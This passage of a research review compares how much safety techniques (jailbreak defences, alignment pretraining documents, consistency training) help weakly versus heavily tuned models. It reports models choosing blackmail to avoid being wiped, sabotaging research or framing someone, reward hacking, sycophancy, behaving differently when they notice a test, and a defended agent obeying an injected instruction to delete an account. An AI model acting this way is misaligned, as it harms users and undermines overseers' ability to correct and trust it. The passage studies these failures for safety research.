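| Circuit breakers | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 66.9 | 87% |
| Circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.1 | 3.8 | 34.3 | 90% |
| SafeDecoding | Vicuna-7B | 83.2 | 3.7 | 79.5 | 96% |
| SafeDecoding | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.3 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 94% |
| Safety-neuron tuning | Vicuna-7B | 65.5 | 4.5 | 61.0 | 93% |
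| Safety-neuron tuning | Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.0 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 98% |
| Consistency training (attention) | Gemma-3-4B | 41.7 | 18.3 | 23.3 | 56% |
| Consistency training (attention) | Gemma-3-27B | 37.3 | 21.7 | 15.7 | 42% |
| Consistency training (attention) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.3 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 12% |
| Consistency training (attention) | Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Consistency training (attention) | Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 24.7 | −20.3 (a rise) | −469% |
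| Consistency training (replies) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 2.9 | 64.9 | 96% |
| MUSE | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7 | 30.3 | 46.4 | 60% |
| MUSE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.2 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 62% |
| Single demonstration | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7 | 2.3 | 74.4 | 97% |
| Single demonstration | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.2 | 1.9 | 43.3 | 96% |
| Single demonstration | GPT-4o | 46.6 | 2.3 | 44.3 | 95% |
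| Single demonstration | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0 | 2.1 | 37.9 | 95% |

(For the single demonstration on Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues give an average of 2.8% in their text, but the eight rates in their results average 2.3%.)

Circuit breakers, SafeDecoding, safety-neuron tuning and MUSE give a much smaller absolute reduction on the strongly tuned model than on the weakly tuned one, but about the same relative reduction. For the single demonstration, the relative gain shrank on the commercial models against many-shot attacks but not against multi-turn attacks. The table averages the two kinds of attack, so this defence looks similar to the first four. Attention-based consistency training is the only defence whose relative gain falls steadily as the starting rate falls.

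The "rate with" column also shows that some techniques bring every model to a similar rate. The five models given attention-based training started between 4% and 42% and ended between 18% and 25%. The four given the single demonstration all ended at about 2%. The size of the reported gain then depends almost entirely on which model the researchers started from. The absolute reduction from the single demonstration is nearly twice as large on Llama-3.1-8B as on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two protected models end within 0.2 percentage points of each other. With circuit breakers, however, the protected Mistral still failed about two and a half times as often as the protected Llama-3.

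GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all production models, but their developers have since released newer ones.

### Other differences between the models

These comparisons keep the technique and the prompts roughly constant, but the models differ in much more than safety training. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B come from different companies, which trained them on different data. The models also differ in size, though size doesn't explain the results in any simple way. Before the attention-based training, Qwen3-4B refused far more than the larger Qwen3-8B, while Gemma-3-4B refused slightly less than Gemma-3-27B. With only two models in a comparison, any of these differences could explain a change in the gain. The five-model ranking is better evidence, but the two models that gained most were both Gemmas, so model family may matter as much as the starting refusal rate.

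Researchers fit some attacks to a particular model, and an attack that works well on one model may be weak on another for reasons unrelated to safety training. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on seven small open models. One attack succeeded on every prompt against Gemma-7B and on none against Llama-2.

Mia and colleagues' figures also differ sharply from older ones for the same models. They measured a 98.7% success rate for the AutoDAN attack on Llama-2-7B-chat, while Xu and colleagues had measured 2% in 2024. In Xu and colleagues' test, the DeepInception attack succeeded on 100% of prompts against Vicuna and 10% against Llama-2. In the newer test the order reversed, with rates of 2.3% and 36.9%. The groups used different graders and probably set up the attacks differently. The average success rate against Llama-2 was 73 points lower than against Vicuna in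 the 2024 test, which made Llama-2 an obvious choice for the strongly tuned model. In the 2026 test, over nine attacks, it was only 11 points lower.

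## How much of an early-training gain is left after post-training?

Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty of comparing different models by applying a technique early in one model's training and measuring its effect before and after post-training. Three studies from 2026 come close to this design. Each adds documents about how an AI should behave to the text a model learns from before it becomes an assistant. Most of the gain survived later training in some of their experiments and almost none did in others, depending largely on what the later training taught.

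### Adding well-behaved AI to the pretraining text

Internet text contains a lot of discussion of AI, much of it about AI behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes models behave badly, and whether documents about well-behaved AI have the opposite effect. They trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained the comparison model on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in midtraining, the last stage of base training. They trained another model on the same text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and makes the right choice.

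Their test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The misaligned option always offers the model some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks that option, and it plays the same role here as the harmful-output rate.

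All the models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs of replies. This was the Olmo 3 recipe without its final reinforcement learning stage. The table gives misalignment rates, in percent, on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents covered. The system prompt in the last column, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, described the model as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

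| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (comparator) | none | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| A short extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

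Before post-training, adding the documents throughout lowered the rate by 35.5 points (a relative reduction of 79%). After post-training, the reduction was 24.2 points (72%) with the "harmless" prompt and 21.7 points (62%) without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues round the rates to whole percentages in their main text, which gives reductions of 36 points (80%) before post-training and 25 points (74%) after it with the "harmless" prompt. On the 1,503 questions for which they had generated no documents, the reduction similarly went from 33.7 points before post-training to 24.2 with the "harmless" prompt, so the model had not simply memorised answers to the test.

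Most of the gain therefore survived, but this post-training was a weak test of it. Tice and colleagues began their questions to the base models by telling the model that it was an AI. The closest match among the post-trained results uses the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", with rates of 41.0% for the comparator and 12.4% for the model with added documents. On that comparison, post-training lowered the comparator's rate by less than 4 points. The safety data mostly concerned toxic text and dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. Tice and colleagues mention this mismatch as a likely reason why the model with added documents got slightly worse during post-training. The mismatch also left the comparator with nearly all its original failures. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have removed more of those failures,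 leaving much less for the documents to improve.

The gain looks much smaller against a stronger baseline. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on the released Olmo 3 7B, which wasn't trained on their documents. Its rate was 15.2% without a system prompt and 13.3% with the "harmless" one, so the model with added documents was only 2 and 4 points better. The earlier Olmo 2 7B reached 7.7% with the "harmless" prompt, better than the 9.3% of the model with added documents. Olmo 3 had much the same SFT and DPO data as the 6.9-billion-parameter models, so its lower rate probably comes from its far longer pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues didn't train a version of Olmo 3 with their documents, so the effect on a model whose rate is already about 15% is unknown.

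The results before post-training were also a poor guide to which version to use. Before post-training, the short extra stage had the lowest rate, 0.9%, and adding the documents throughout had the highest of the three. After post-training, with no system prompt, the model that saw the documents throughout had the lowest rate, and the midtraining-only version had lost nearly three quarters of its percentage-point gain. With the "harmless" prompt, the extra stage did as well as adding the documents throughout and used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

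A model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining had a misalignment rate of 50.8% before post-training, higher than the comparator's. After post-training, its rate without a system prompt was 26.9%, lower than the comparator's 34.9%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. A model trained on these documents only near the end of base training still had a higher rate than the comparator after post-training, at around 45%.

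The test only asks a model to choose between two written options, and a model that picks the good one may still behave badly when it carries out a long task. Each model comes from a single training run. The added documents lowered the average score on seven general capability tests from 49% to 45%, though the late-stage versions lost only 2 points.

### The blackmail test at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried similar documents on its own models in response to a test in which a model handles email for a fictional organisation. The model learns from the messages that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can let the wipe go ahead, raise a legitimate objection or threaten to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

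In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat, without tools for tasks such as sending emails or running code. They think that in situations this data didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of whom come from science fiction.

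The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when base models were trained on a large set of synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave), together with stories about AI characters who act well. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The drop is 46 percentage points, or 71% in relative terms. The comparison model appears to be the same base model with only light fine-tuning on general chat data, since Kutasov and colleagues describe such a model for their closely related experiments. It had not gone through Anthropic's full safety training, so the 46 points are a gain over a weakly tuned model.

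The post also reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The figures are averages over three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues then fine-tuned it on several sets of example conversations.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
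|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4 as released) | none | 22% | – | – |
| Scenarios like the test, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% | 7 | 32% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% | 19 | 86% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% | 21 | 95% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% | 21 | 95% |

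The comparator, the test and the headroom are the same in every row, yet the reduction ranges from 7 points to 21. If Kutasov and colleagues had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the production model had little left to gain from this kind of training. The gain from the advice data also depended on a final rewrite of its replies to fit the constitution more closely. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. A small gain on a production model can come from poor training data as well as from a lack of headroom.

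The test also overstated the benefit of some of this data. Training on scenarios that resembled the test lowered the measured rate but did not improve results on a broader automated check of the model's behaviour. The advice data, which looked much less like the test, improved those results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained using test-like scenarios, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

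Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains from documents would last by training four versions of a smaller Claude model. They trained one only with SFT on general chat and tool-use data, and another on the constitutional documents before the same SFT. The other two were trained on the documents and then on higher-quality examples, one on examples of harmless behaviour and the other on answers about the model's values. All four then had reinforcement learning in settings that reward harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned at the start of this stage stayed ahead throughout, and the researchers conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning worked better together.

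They also found that documents, example conversations and more varied reinforcement learning each helped even when the other two were already in use. To vary the reinforcement learning, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, and the misalignment rate fell faster during training even though the model never needed the tools. These combined gains are good evidence that one kind of safety training doesn't always make the next redundant. The three methods used very different data, which may be why they didn't all prevent the same failures.

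But as with Tice and colleagues' models, the later training had left most of the problem in place. Anthropic's shorter post, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, describes running a scaled-down version of the company's post-training on a small model. The misalignment rate fell only slightly and stopped improving early on, so there were still many failures for the documents to prevent. The reinforcement learning in the four-version experiment also rewarded the same general kind of behaviour as the documents, so the experiment did not test what happens when later training rewards something else, such as finishing a coding task by any means available.

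The blackmail test can't be used to settle these questions for newer models. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on it, which leaves no room to measure differences between them. Readers also can't credit the documents alone for these scores. Anthropic changed several other parts of its training over the same period, and Haiku 4.5 was one of two released models that it trained on scenarios like the test.

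Some of the zeros may also be due more to the test than to the model. In a passage from Haiku 4.5's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to give full results on an expanded version of the test. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation. Later Claude models also took unauthorised actions in some of the new simulated scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

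### A fictional shipping office

Gains survived in both of these studies, but neither study made the later training work against them. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the later training work against the early gains. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter and pick crews by skill, workload and time since their last job, or it can pick the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, a model can't have learned its rules in pretraining.

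Baines and colleagues trained some base models on documents about clerks who follow the charter. The control models were trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text, so any difference between them comes from the documents' content rather than from extra training. All the models were then given brief general instruction training and fine-tuned on 8,192 examples of crew assignments. The content of these examples varied. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the price always pointed to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which one the clerk was following. In the charter version, they pointed to different crews, and the clerk always followed the charter.

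The test then used voyages where the charter and the price pointed to different crews. The table shows how often, in percent, the models chose the charter's crew after training on 190 million tokens of documents or control text (higher is better). GLM-4.5-Air is an open model with about 110 billion parameters, roughly four times as many as Gemma 3 27B.

| Fine-tuning examples | Rules tested | GLM: control | GLM: charter documents | Gemma: control | Gemma: charter documents |
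|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | in the examples | 37 | 90 | 43 | 75 |
| 98% ambiguous, 2% favouring the cheapest crew | in the examples | 5 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| All following the charter | in the examples | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| All following the charter | left out of the examples | 19 | 53 | 26 | 37 |

When fine-tuning taught the rules directly, the documents added nothing on GLM and 2 points on Gemma. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the control models already followed the charter 96% to 98% of the time. Even so, a developer doesn't need the earlier documents for a behaviour that later training can demonstrate and teach this well.

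Documents are supposed to help with behaviour that later training doesn't demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples while keeping them in the documents. Compared with a well-matched control, the documents raised compliance with those two rules by 34 points on GLM and 11 on Gemma, but GLM still broke them in about half of cases and Gemma in nearly two thirds.

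Part of the gain also came from worked examples inside the documents, which showed a clerk applying a rule to a particular set of crews. Replacing the examples of the two left-out rules with general descriptions reduced the gain on both models. In a related experiment on the smaller Gemma 3 12B, with ambiguous fine-tuning, ordinary documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents without any worked examples raised it only to 37%. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that describing good principles will cover situations nobody thought to demonstrate.

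Conflicting data had an even larger effect. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples with ones in which the clerk ignored the charter and took the cheapest crew. On GLM, the documents' gain over the control fell from 53 points to 8. The documents had prevented 84% of the control's failures to follow the charter, but now prevented only 8%. Using a billion tokens of documents instead of 190 million raised charter-following only from 13% to 17%. On Gemma 3 27B, the model with charter documents did slightly worse than its control.

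The 2% figure makes the documents look weaker than they were, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both ways of choosing a crew. Only the 164 conflicting examples showed which to follow, and all of them favoured price. A production model's training data would probably contain many clear examples of good behaviour alongside a few bad ones. Baines and colleagues tried a more balanced mixture on GLM, with 10% of the examples favouring the charter and 10% favouring price, and most of the documents' effect still disappeared. The one exception was when they trained GLM on documents about profit-seeking clerks and then added 2% of examples favouring the charter. It still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control.

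Asking the models about the charter would not have revealed the change. The GLM models with and without 2% conflicting data answered questions about the rules with similar accuracy, and were similarly likely to endorse following rules over making a profit. On the assignments, however, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the released, instruction-tuned Gemma 4 26B. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the documents' gain over the control was 34 points according to the paper's text, or 20 points (40% compared with 20%) according to its results table. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments, the gain was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.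 When the models could reason before answering, the charter model had a moderate lead, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then picked the cheapest crew anyway. This comparison is less well controlled than the others, because the control model was trained on 50 million tokens of text and the charter model on 190 million.

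In a second fictional setting, an invented version of Python, the models learned some rules from documents alone and others from both documents and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved their use of the rules it demonstrated but reduced their use of the rules taught only by documents, even though it did not contradict them.

### How the results fit together

Baines and colleagues' results conflict less with the other two studies than they first appear to. Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly dealt with other kinds of harm, and the scaled-down training at Anthropic did little about blackmail, so the comparison model in both studies still had most of its failures. The documents also helped in the closest equivalents from the shipping experiments, which were ambiguous fine-tuning and the two rules left out of the examples. The gain disappeared when later training taught the same behaviour well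 or gave examples of the opposite.

The results for reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile. It preserved the gain at Anthropic, but in the shipping office it removed most of the gain when the model answered without reasoning. This may be because Anthropic's rewards favoured harmless behaviour, while those in the shipping office were equally compatible with following the charter and ignoring it. Baines and colleagues also cite a 2026 OpenAI study by Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Production models now go through a great deal of reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and other tasks that have little to do with safety. Whether early gains survive that training matters more to developers than whether they survive reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

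All of these experiments fall short of a full production pipeline. Tice and colleagues' models are the furthest from production scale. Each cost about $35,000 to train, and none went through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues used much larger models but limited instruction training to about a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training, and they tested a choice between fictional crews that has no direct connection to harm. Most of their results come from one training run per condition. They also copied public methods and expect leading AI companies to have better ones.

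Kutasov and colleagues worked with a production model and Anthropic's own data, and Anthropic has used their methods in every model since Claude Opus 4.5. But their largest reported gain from documents, the fall from 65% to 19%, came from a base model with light chat training. The experiment that tracked the documents' effect through reinforcement learning used a smaller model and only part of Anthropic's training. To find out how much the documents add to a finished Claude model, Anthropic would have to run its whole pipeline with and without them, then compare the two models on a test that the one trained without the documents still fails.

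## Why does the added benefit shrink on a heavily tuned model?

A safety technique can do less for a production model than for an undefended one for four main reasons. The production model may have fewer failures left to prevent (less headroom). Its earlier training may already prevent the failures that the technique is good at preventing (overlap). The technique may damage that earlier training, causing new failures that cancel part of the gain (interference). Finally, the first study may have overestimated the gain because the researchers tried many variants and reported the highest-scoring one. Some of that score was probably luck, so the gain would shrink even if somebody repeated the experiment on the same undefended model.

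A company would respond differently to each cause. If the cause is overlap, it should look for a technique that prevents other kinds of failure. If it is interference, better training data might be enough. If the technique's first result was luck, the technique may not be worth using at all. The company can't tell which cause applies from a single pair of before-and-after rates.

### Easy failures and hard failures

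As an invented example, suppose an undefended model fails on 60 of 100 test prompts. Fifty of these failures are easy to prevent, such as answering a plainly worded request for malware, and 10 are hard to prevent, such as answering a cleverly disguised one. A new technique prevents 90% of the easy failures and 10% of the hard ones. A production model's earlier training already prevents nearly all the easy failures but few of the hard ones.

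| Model | Easy failures | Hard failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Undefended, with the technique | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Production | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Production, with the technique | 0.1 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

On the undefended model, the technique cuts the failure rate by 46 points, a relative reduction of 77%. If it also prevented 77% of the production model's failures, that model's rate would fall from 9% to 2.1%, a gain of 6.9 points. Reduced headroom alone therefore shrinks the gain from 46 points to 6.9. The actual gain is 1.7 points, and overlap accounts for the remaining 5.2-point difference.

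The technique works as well as before on each kind of failure, preventing 90% of easy failures and 10% of hard ones. But easy failures made up five sixths of the undefended model's total and make up only a ninth of the production model's, so the overall relative reduction drops from 77% to 19%. Anyone who applied the published 77% to the production model would expect a final failure rate less than a third of the real one.

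### When gains multiply and when they don't

The general rule comes from software engineering. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) asked how many faults remain in a program after two different checks, such as running tests and analysing the code. Their model also applies to safety training if we replace faults with types of failure.

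Let *p*ᵢ be the undefended model's rate for failures of type *i*, and *P* its total rate. Let *a*ᵢ be the share of those failures that earlier training leaves in place, and *b*ᵢ the share that the new technique leaves. If the technique is equally effective against a given type with or without the earlier training, the rate with both is

Σ *p*ᵢ *a*ᵢ *b*ᵢ = *P* × [mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + Cov(*a*, *b*)]

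The means and the covariance weight each type by its share of the undefended model's failures. The covariance is positive when the two kinds of training tend to miss the same types of failure, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. In the example, earlier training leaves 15% of failures on average and the technique leaves 23.3%. Multiplying these by the undefended model's 60% failure rate gives 2.1%, the rate a reader would predict from the published result. The covariance is about 0.087, which multiplied by the same 60% adds 5.2 points and brings the rate to 7.3%.

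When the covariance is zero, as when a technique prevents the same share of every type of failure, the effects multiply and the technique's relative reduction is the same on both models. When the covariance is positive, the effects overlap. In the extreme case, the new technique is redundant because it can't prevent any of the failures that earlier training left. When the covariance is negative, the techniques complement each other, and the relative reduction is larger on the production model. If no type of failure responds to both techniques, the gain in percentage points is the same on both models.

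Testing only the undefended model can't show which of these cases applies. Each technique in the next table reduces the undefended model's rate from 60% to 14%, so four papers could report identical results.

| Easy failures prevented | Hard failures prevented | Undefended model's rate | Production model's rate | Gain on the production model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0% | 60% → 14% | 9% → 8.1% | 0.9 points |
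| 90% | 10% | 60% → 14% | 9% → 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| 77% | 77% | 60% → 14% | 9% → 2.1% | 6.9 points |
| 72% | 100% | 60% → 14% | 9% → 0.3% | 8.7 points |

Littlewood and colleagues also proved that repeating one technique never works better than multiplying the effects would predict, and works worse whenever some faults are harder for it to find than others. If the technique in the example could act twice on the undefended model with the same effect each time, the second round would lower the rate from 14% to 8.6%, whereas multiplying the effects would predict 3.3%. Adding another set of refusal examples to a model already trained on many may come close to this case.

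The work grew out of attempts to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program. Engineers had hoped that the versions would fail independently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) describes an earlier model by Eckhardt and Lee, which showed that independently developed versions still tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for everybody. Flight software, for example, is more likely to fail when landing in turbulent wind than in level flight, whoever wrote it. Littlewood and Miller showed that if teams used different methods, their versions could in theory fail together less often than if the failures were independent. According to the 2000 paper, this may be unlikely in practice for whole programs but is more plausible for methods of finding faults.

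### Do safety techniques prevent the same failures?

Measuring the covariance directly would require separate results for each type of failure, with each technique alone and with both together. Most of the available evidence is about how safety training works inside a model, which is only indirectly relevant to overlap.

The best-known result comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the pretrained and safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, by their next-token predictions at each position in a harmful answer. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, because the training has mainly changed how a reply begins.

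The researchers checked this by supplying the opening of the model's reply. Pretrained Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When its replies had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The safety-trained version almost never answered these instructions harmfully, but it did so 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

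Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the example refusals refuse from the first words, because nobody writes examples that begin to comply with a harmful request and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what it would say after one. If both stages teach the same shortcut, a new technique that also promotes refusals in the opening words may mostly duplicate their effect, and an attack that gets past those words may defeat them all.

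Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found that three safety-training methods work through a shared mechanism. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with an object, such as "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb". They then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning, which also trains the model away from the harmful answer. All three methods made small changes to the weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs, moving them towards a layer's null space, the set of inputs that the layer turns into zero. Jailbreak inputs produced similar internal activity to safe inputs, so they didn't trigger this change. That would make the three methods miss the same attacks. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama models, but those checks compared pretrained models with finished chat models, so they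 could not distinguish the effects of the three methods.

None of this proves that two techniques overlap. Qi and colleagues compared models before and after whole packages of safety training, and did not measure whether one technique prevents the same failures as another. Two techniques could both make "I cannot" more likely, but for different requests. SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens of a reply, where Llama-2's own safety training has most of its effect. If changing the same tokens meant preventing the same failures, SafeDecoding would have been largely redundant on Llama-2, but in Xu and colleagues' tests it prevented about the same share of failures there as on the weakly tuned Vicuna.

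Defences that share a mechanism can also add to each other, but they can make the model less helpful. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, studied defences for LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. Some defences made the model more inclined to refuse everything, while others helped it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Combining two defences that encouraged refusal made the model safer still, but also less helpful. Pairing one from each group gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness. A second defence of the same kind can therefore lower the harmful-output rate simply by making the model refuse more. These models also had plenty of room to improve, since the larger one, without a defence, resisted only 10% of the harmful queries on one test set and 30% on another.

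Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, addressed the question by argument, listing seven conditions under which a safety technique might fail, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. They then judged which of seven techniques would fail under each. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, were vulnerable to the same six conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was vulnerable to five of those six. By contrast, representation engineering (the family that includes circuit breakers) shared only one weakness with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

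Circuit breakers prevented about the same share of failures on the strongly tuned Llama-3 as on Mistral, which fits this analysis. But one match is weak evidence, and Dung and Mai were writing about catastrophic failures of future systems. They also describe their judgements as exploratory and uncertain.

### When new training damages old training

The mixture formula assumes that earlier training doesn't change how the technique affects each type of failure. That assumption fails when the technique interferes with earlier safety training. An undefended model has little safety training to damage, so the interference may not appear until someone tries the technique on a model that has a lot.

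When the possible gain is small, even slight damage can cancel it. Suppose the technique in the invented example also weakened the production model's earlier training, adding 2 points of new failures. The production model's rate would then rise from 9% to 9.3%, even though the same technique gained 46 points on the undefended model.

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its safety training, even when the data is harmless. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on harmless data, its harmful-output rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, to 15.4% after database queries and to 3.3% after school maths problems. The damage depended heavily on the model, as Gemma's rate started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9%. When the researchers penalised large changes to the first five tokens of the reply, Llama-2's rate stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%, which suggests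 that much of the damage was to the refusals that open its replies. A safety technique that uses fine-tuning could do the same kind of damage while it fixes something else, although the harmless data in this study wasn't meant to improve safety.

Africa and Mani (2026), two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that consistency training could increase misbehaviour. They used the term for any training that makes a model agree with itself, including across several answers to one prompt. They tested seven versions on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways. One group learned to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking), and another learned to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem (sycophancy).

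The version that makes a model's internal activity more consistent reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points on average but increased sycophancy by 18.8. The version that trains on the model's replies reduced reward hacking by 48.5 points and increased sycophancy by 10.0, though the increase was not statistically significant. Irpan and colleagues had used similar versions successfully against sycophancy in Google's models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave good answers to plain questions, but the deliberately sycophantic models often did not, so training them to repeat their own answers reinforced the fault.

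The choice of outputs also seems to matter. Sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points) when Africa and Mani trained models on the models' own answers without selection or revision, but it rose by 7.8 points when the models first revised their answers. Results varied widely between runs, and several of the effects for individual methods were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper also reports one method's average reduction in reward hacking as both 27.7 and 21.5 points.

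This is good evidence that the same training can help one model and harm another, but not good evidence that interference explains small gains on production models. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on the pretrained versions but lowered it by 0.2 points on the instruction-tuned ones, so post-training protected the models from becoming more sycophantic. The clearest case of damage to a strongly tuned model is still the sharp rise in Qwen3-4B's harmful answers in Gautam and colleagues' experiment.

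Africa and Mani also ran StrongREJECT, a general test of harmful answers on which zero means no harmful compliance. The models' average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The starting score was so close to zero that almost any change would be a rise, so the average increase is more informative than the number of runs that rose. Consistency training may not be the specific cause, since Qi and colleagues saw larger rises after fine-tuning on harmless data.

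Li and Zhao (2026) claim in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that extra safety training can leave a model that uses tools worse off than no defence. Their example is training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. One hidden instruction asked for a user's account to be deleted as part of a supposed software test. The original model refused, but the defended one deleted the account, and it obeyed 78% of attacks of this kind. Defended models also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Li and Zhao think the training taught the models to react to suspicious words instead of judging whether the user had authorised the action. Their position paper only summarises experiments from their own earlier work, so the figures need independent confirmation.

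### When the best of many variants is lucky

Researchers tend to try several versions of a technique, varying the data, the learning rate and the length of training, then report the one that worked best. This is sensible, but the best score is usually partly due to chance.

Suppose researchers test ten variants on an undefended model, with 200 prompts for each, and every variant has a true harmful-output rate of 14%. Random variation in the prompts and replies gives each measured rate a standard error of about 2.5 points. The best of ten independent results will on average be about 1.5 standard errors better than the true rate, so the best variant's measured rate will be about 10%, and its gain will appear to be 50 points instead of 46. The excess will be smaller if all the variants answer the same prompts, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

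An error of 4 points from luck can't explain a fall from 46 points to 1.7, but it is a good reason to doubt a small reported gain. If a production model had a 9% failure rate and ten variants with no real effect were each tested on 200 prompts, the best of them would seem to gain about 3 points, which is more than the real gain of 1.7 in the example.

Choosing which model to report can mislead readers in a similar way, even when luck plays no part. Gautam and colleagues published results for all five of their models. If they had reported only Gemma-3-4B, readers would have seen a gain of 23 points, when the average over the five was about 4. Most of that gap probably reflects real differences between the models, so exposing the problem would require trying the technique on other models rather than repeating the test on Gemma-3-4B.

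### What evidence would separate the causes

To tell the causes apart, researchers need results for each type of failure on the production model and a repeat of the original experiment with new prompts.

| Cause | Result on the production model | Repeat on the undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| Less headroom | The relative reduction is unchanged, overall and within each type of failure | The original gain returns |
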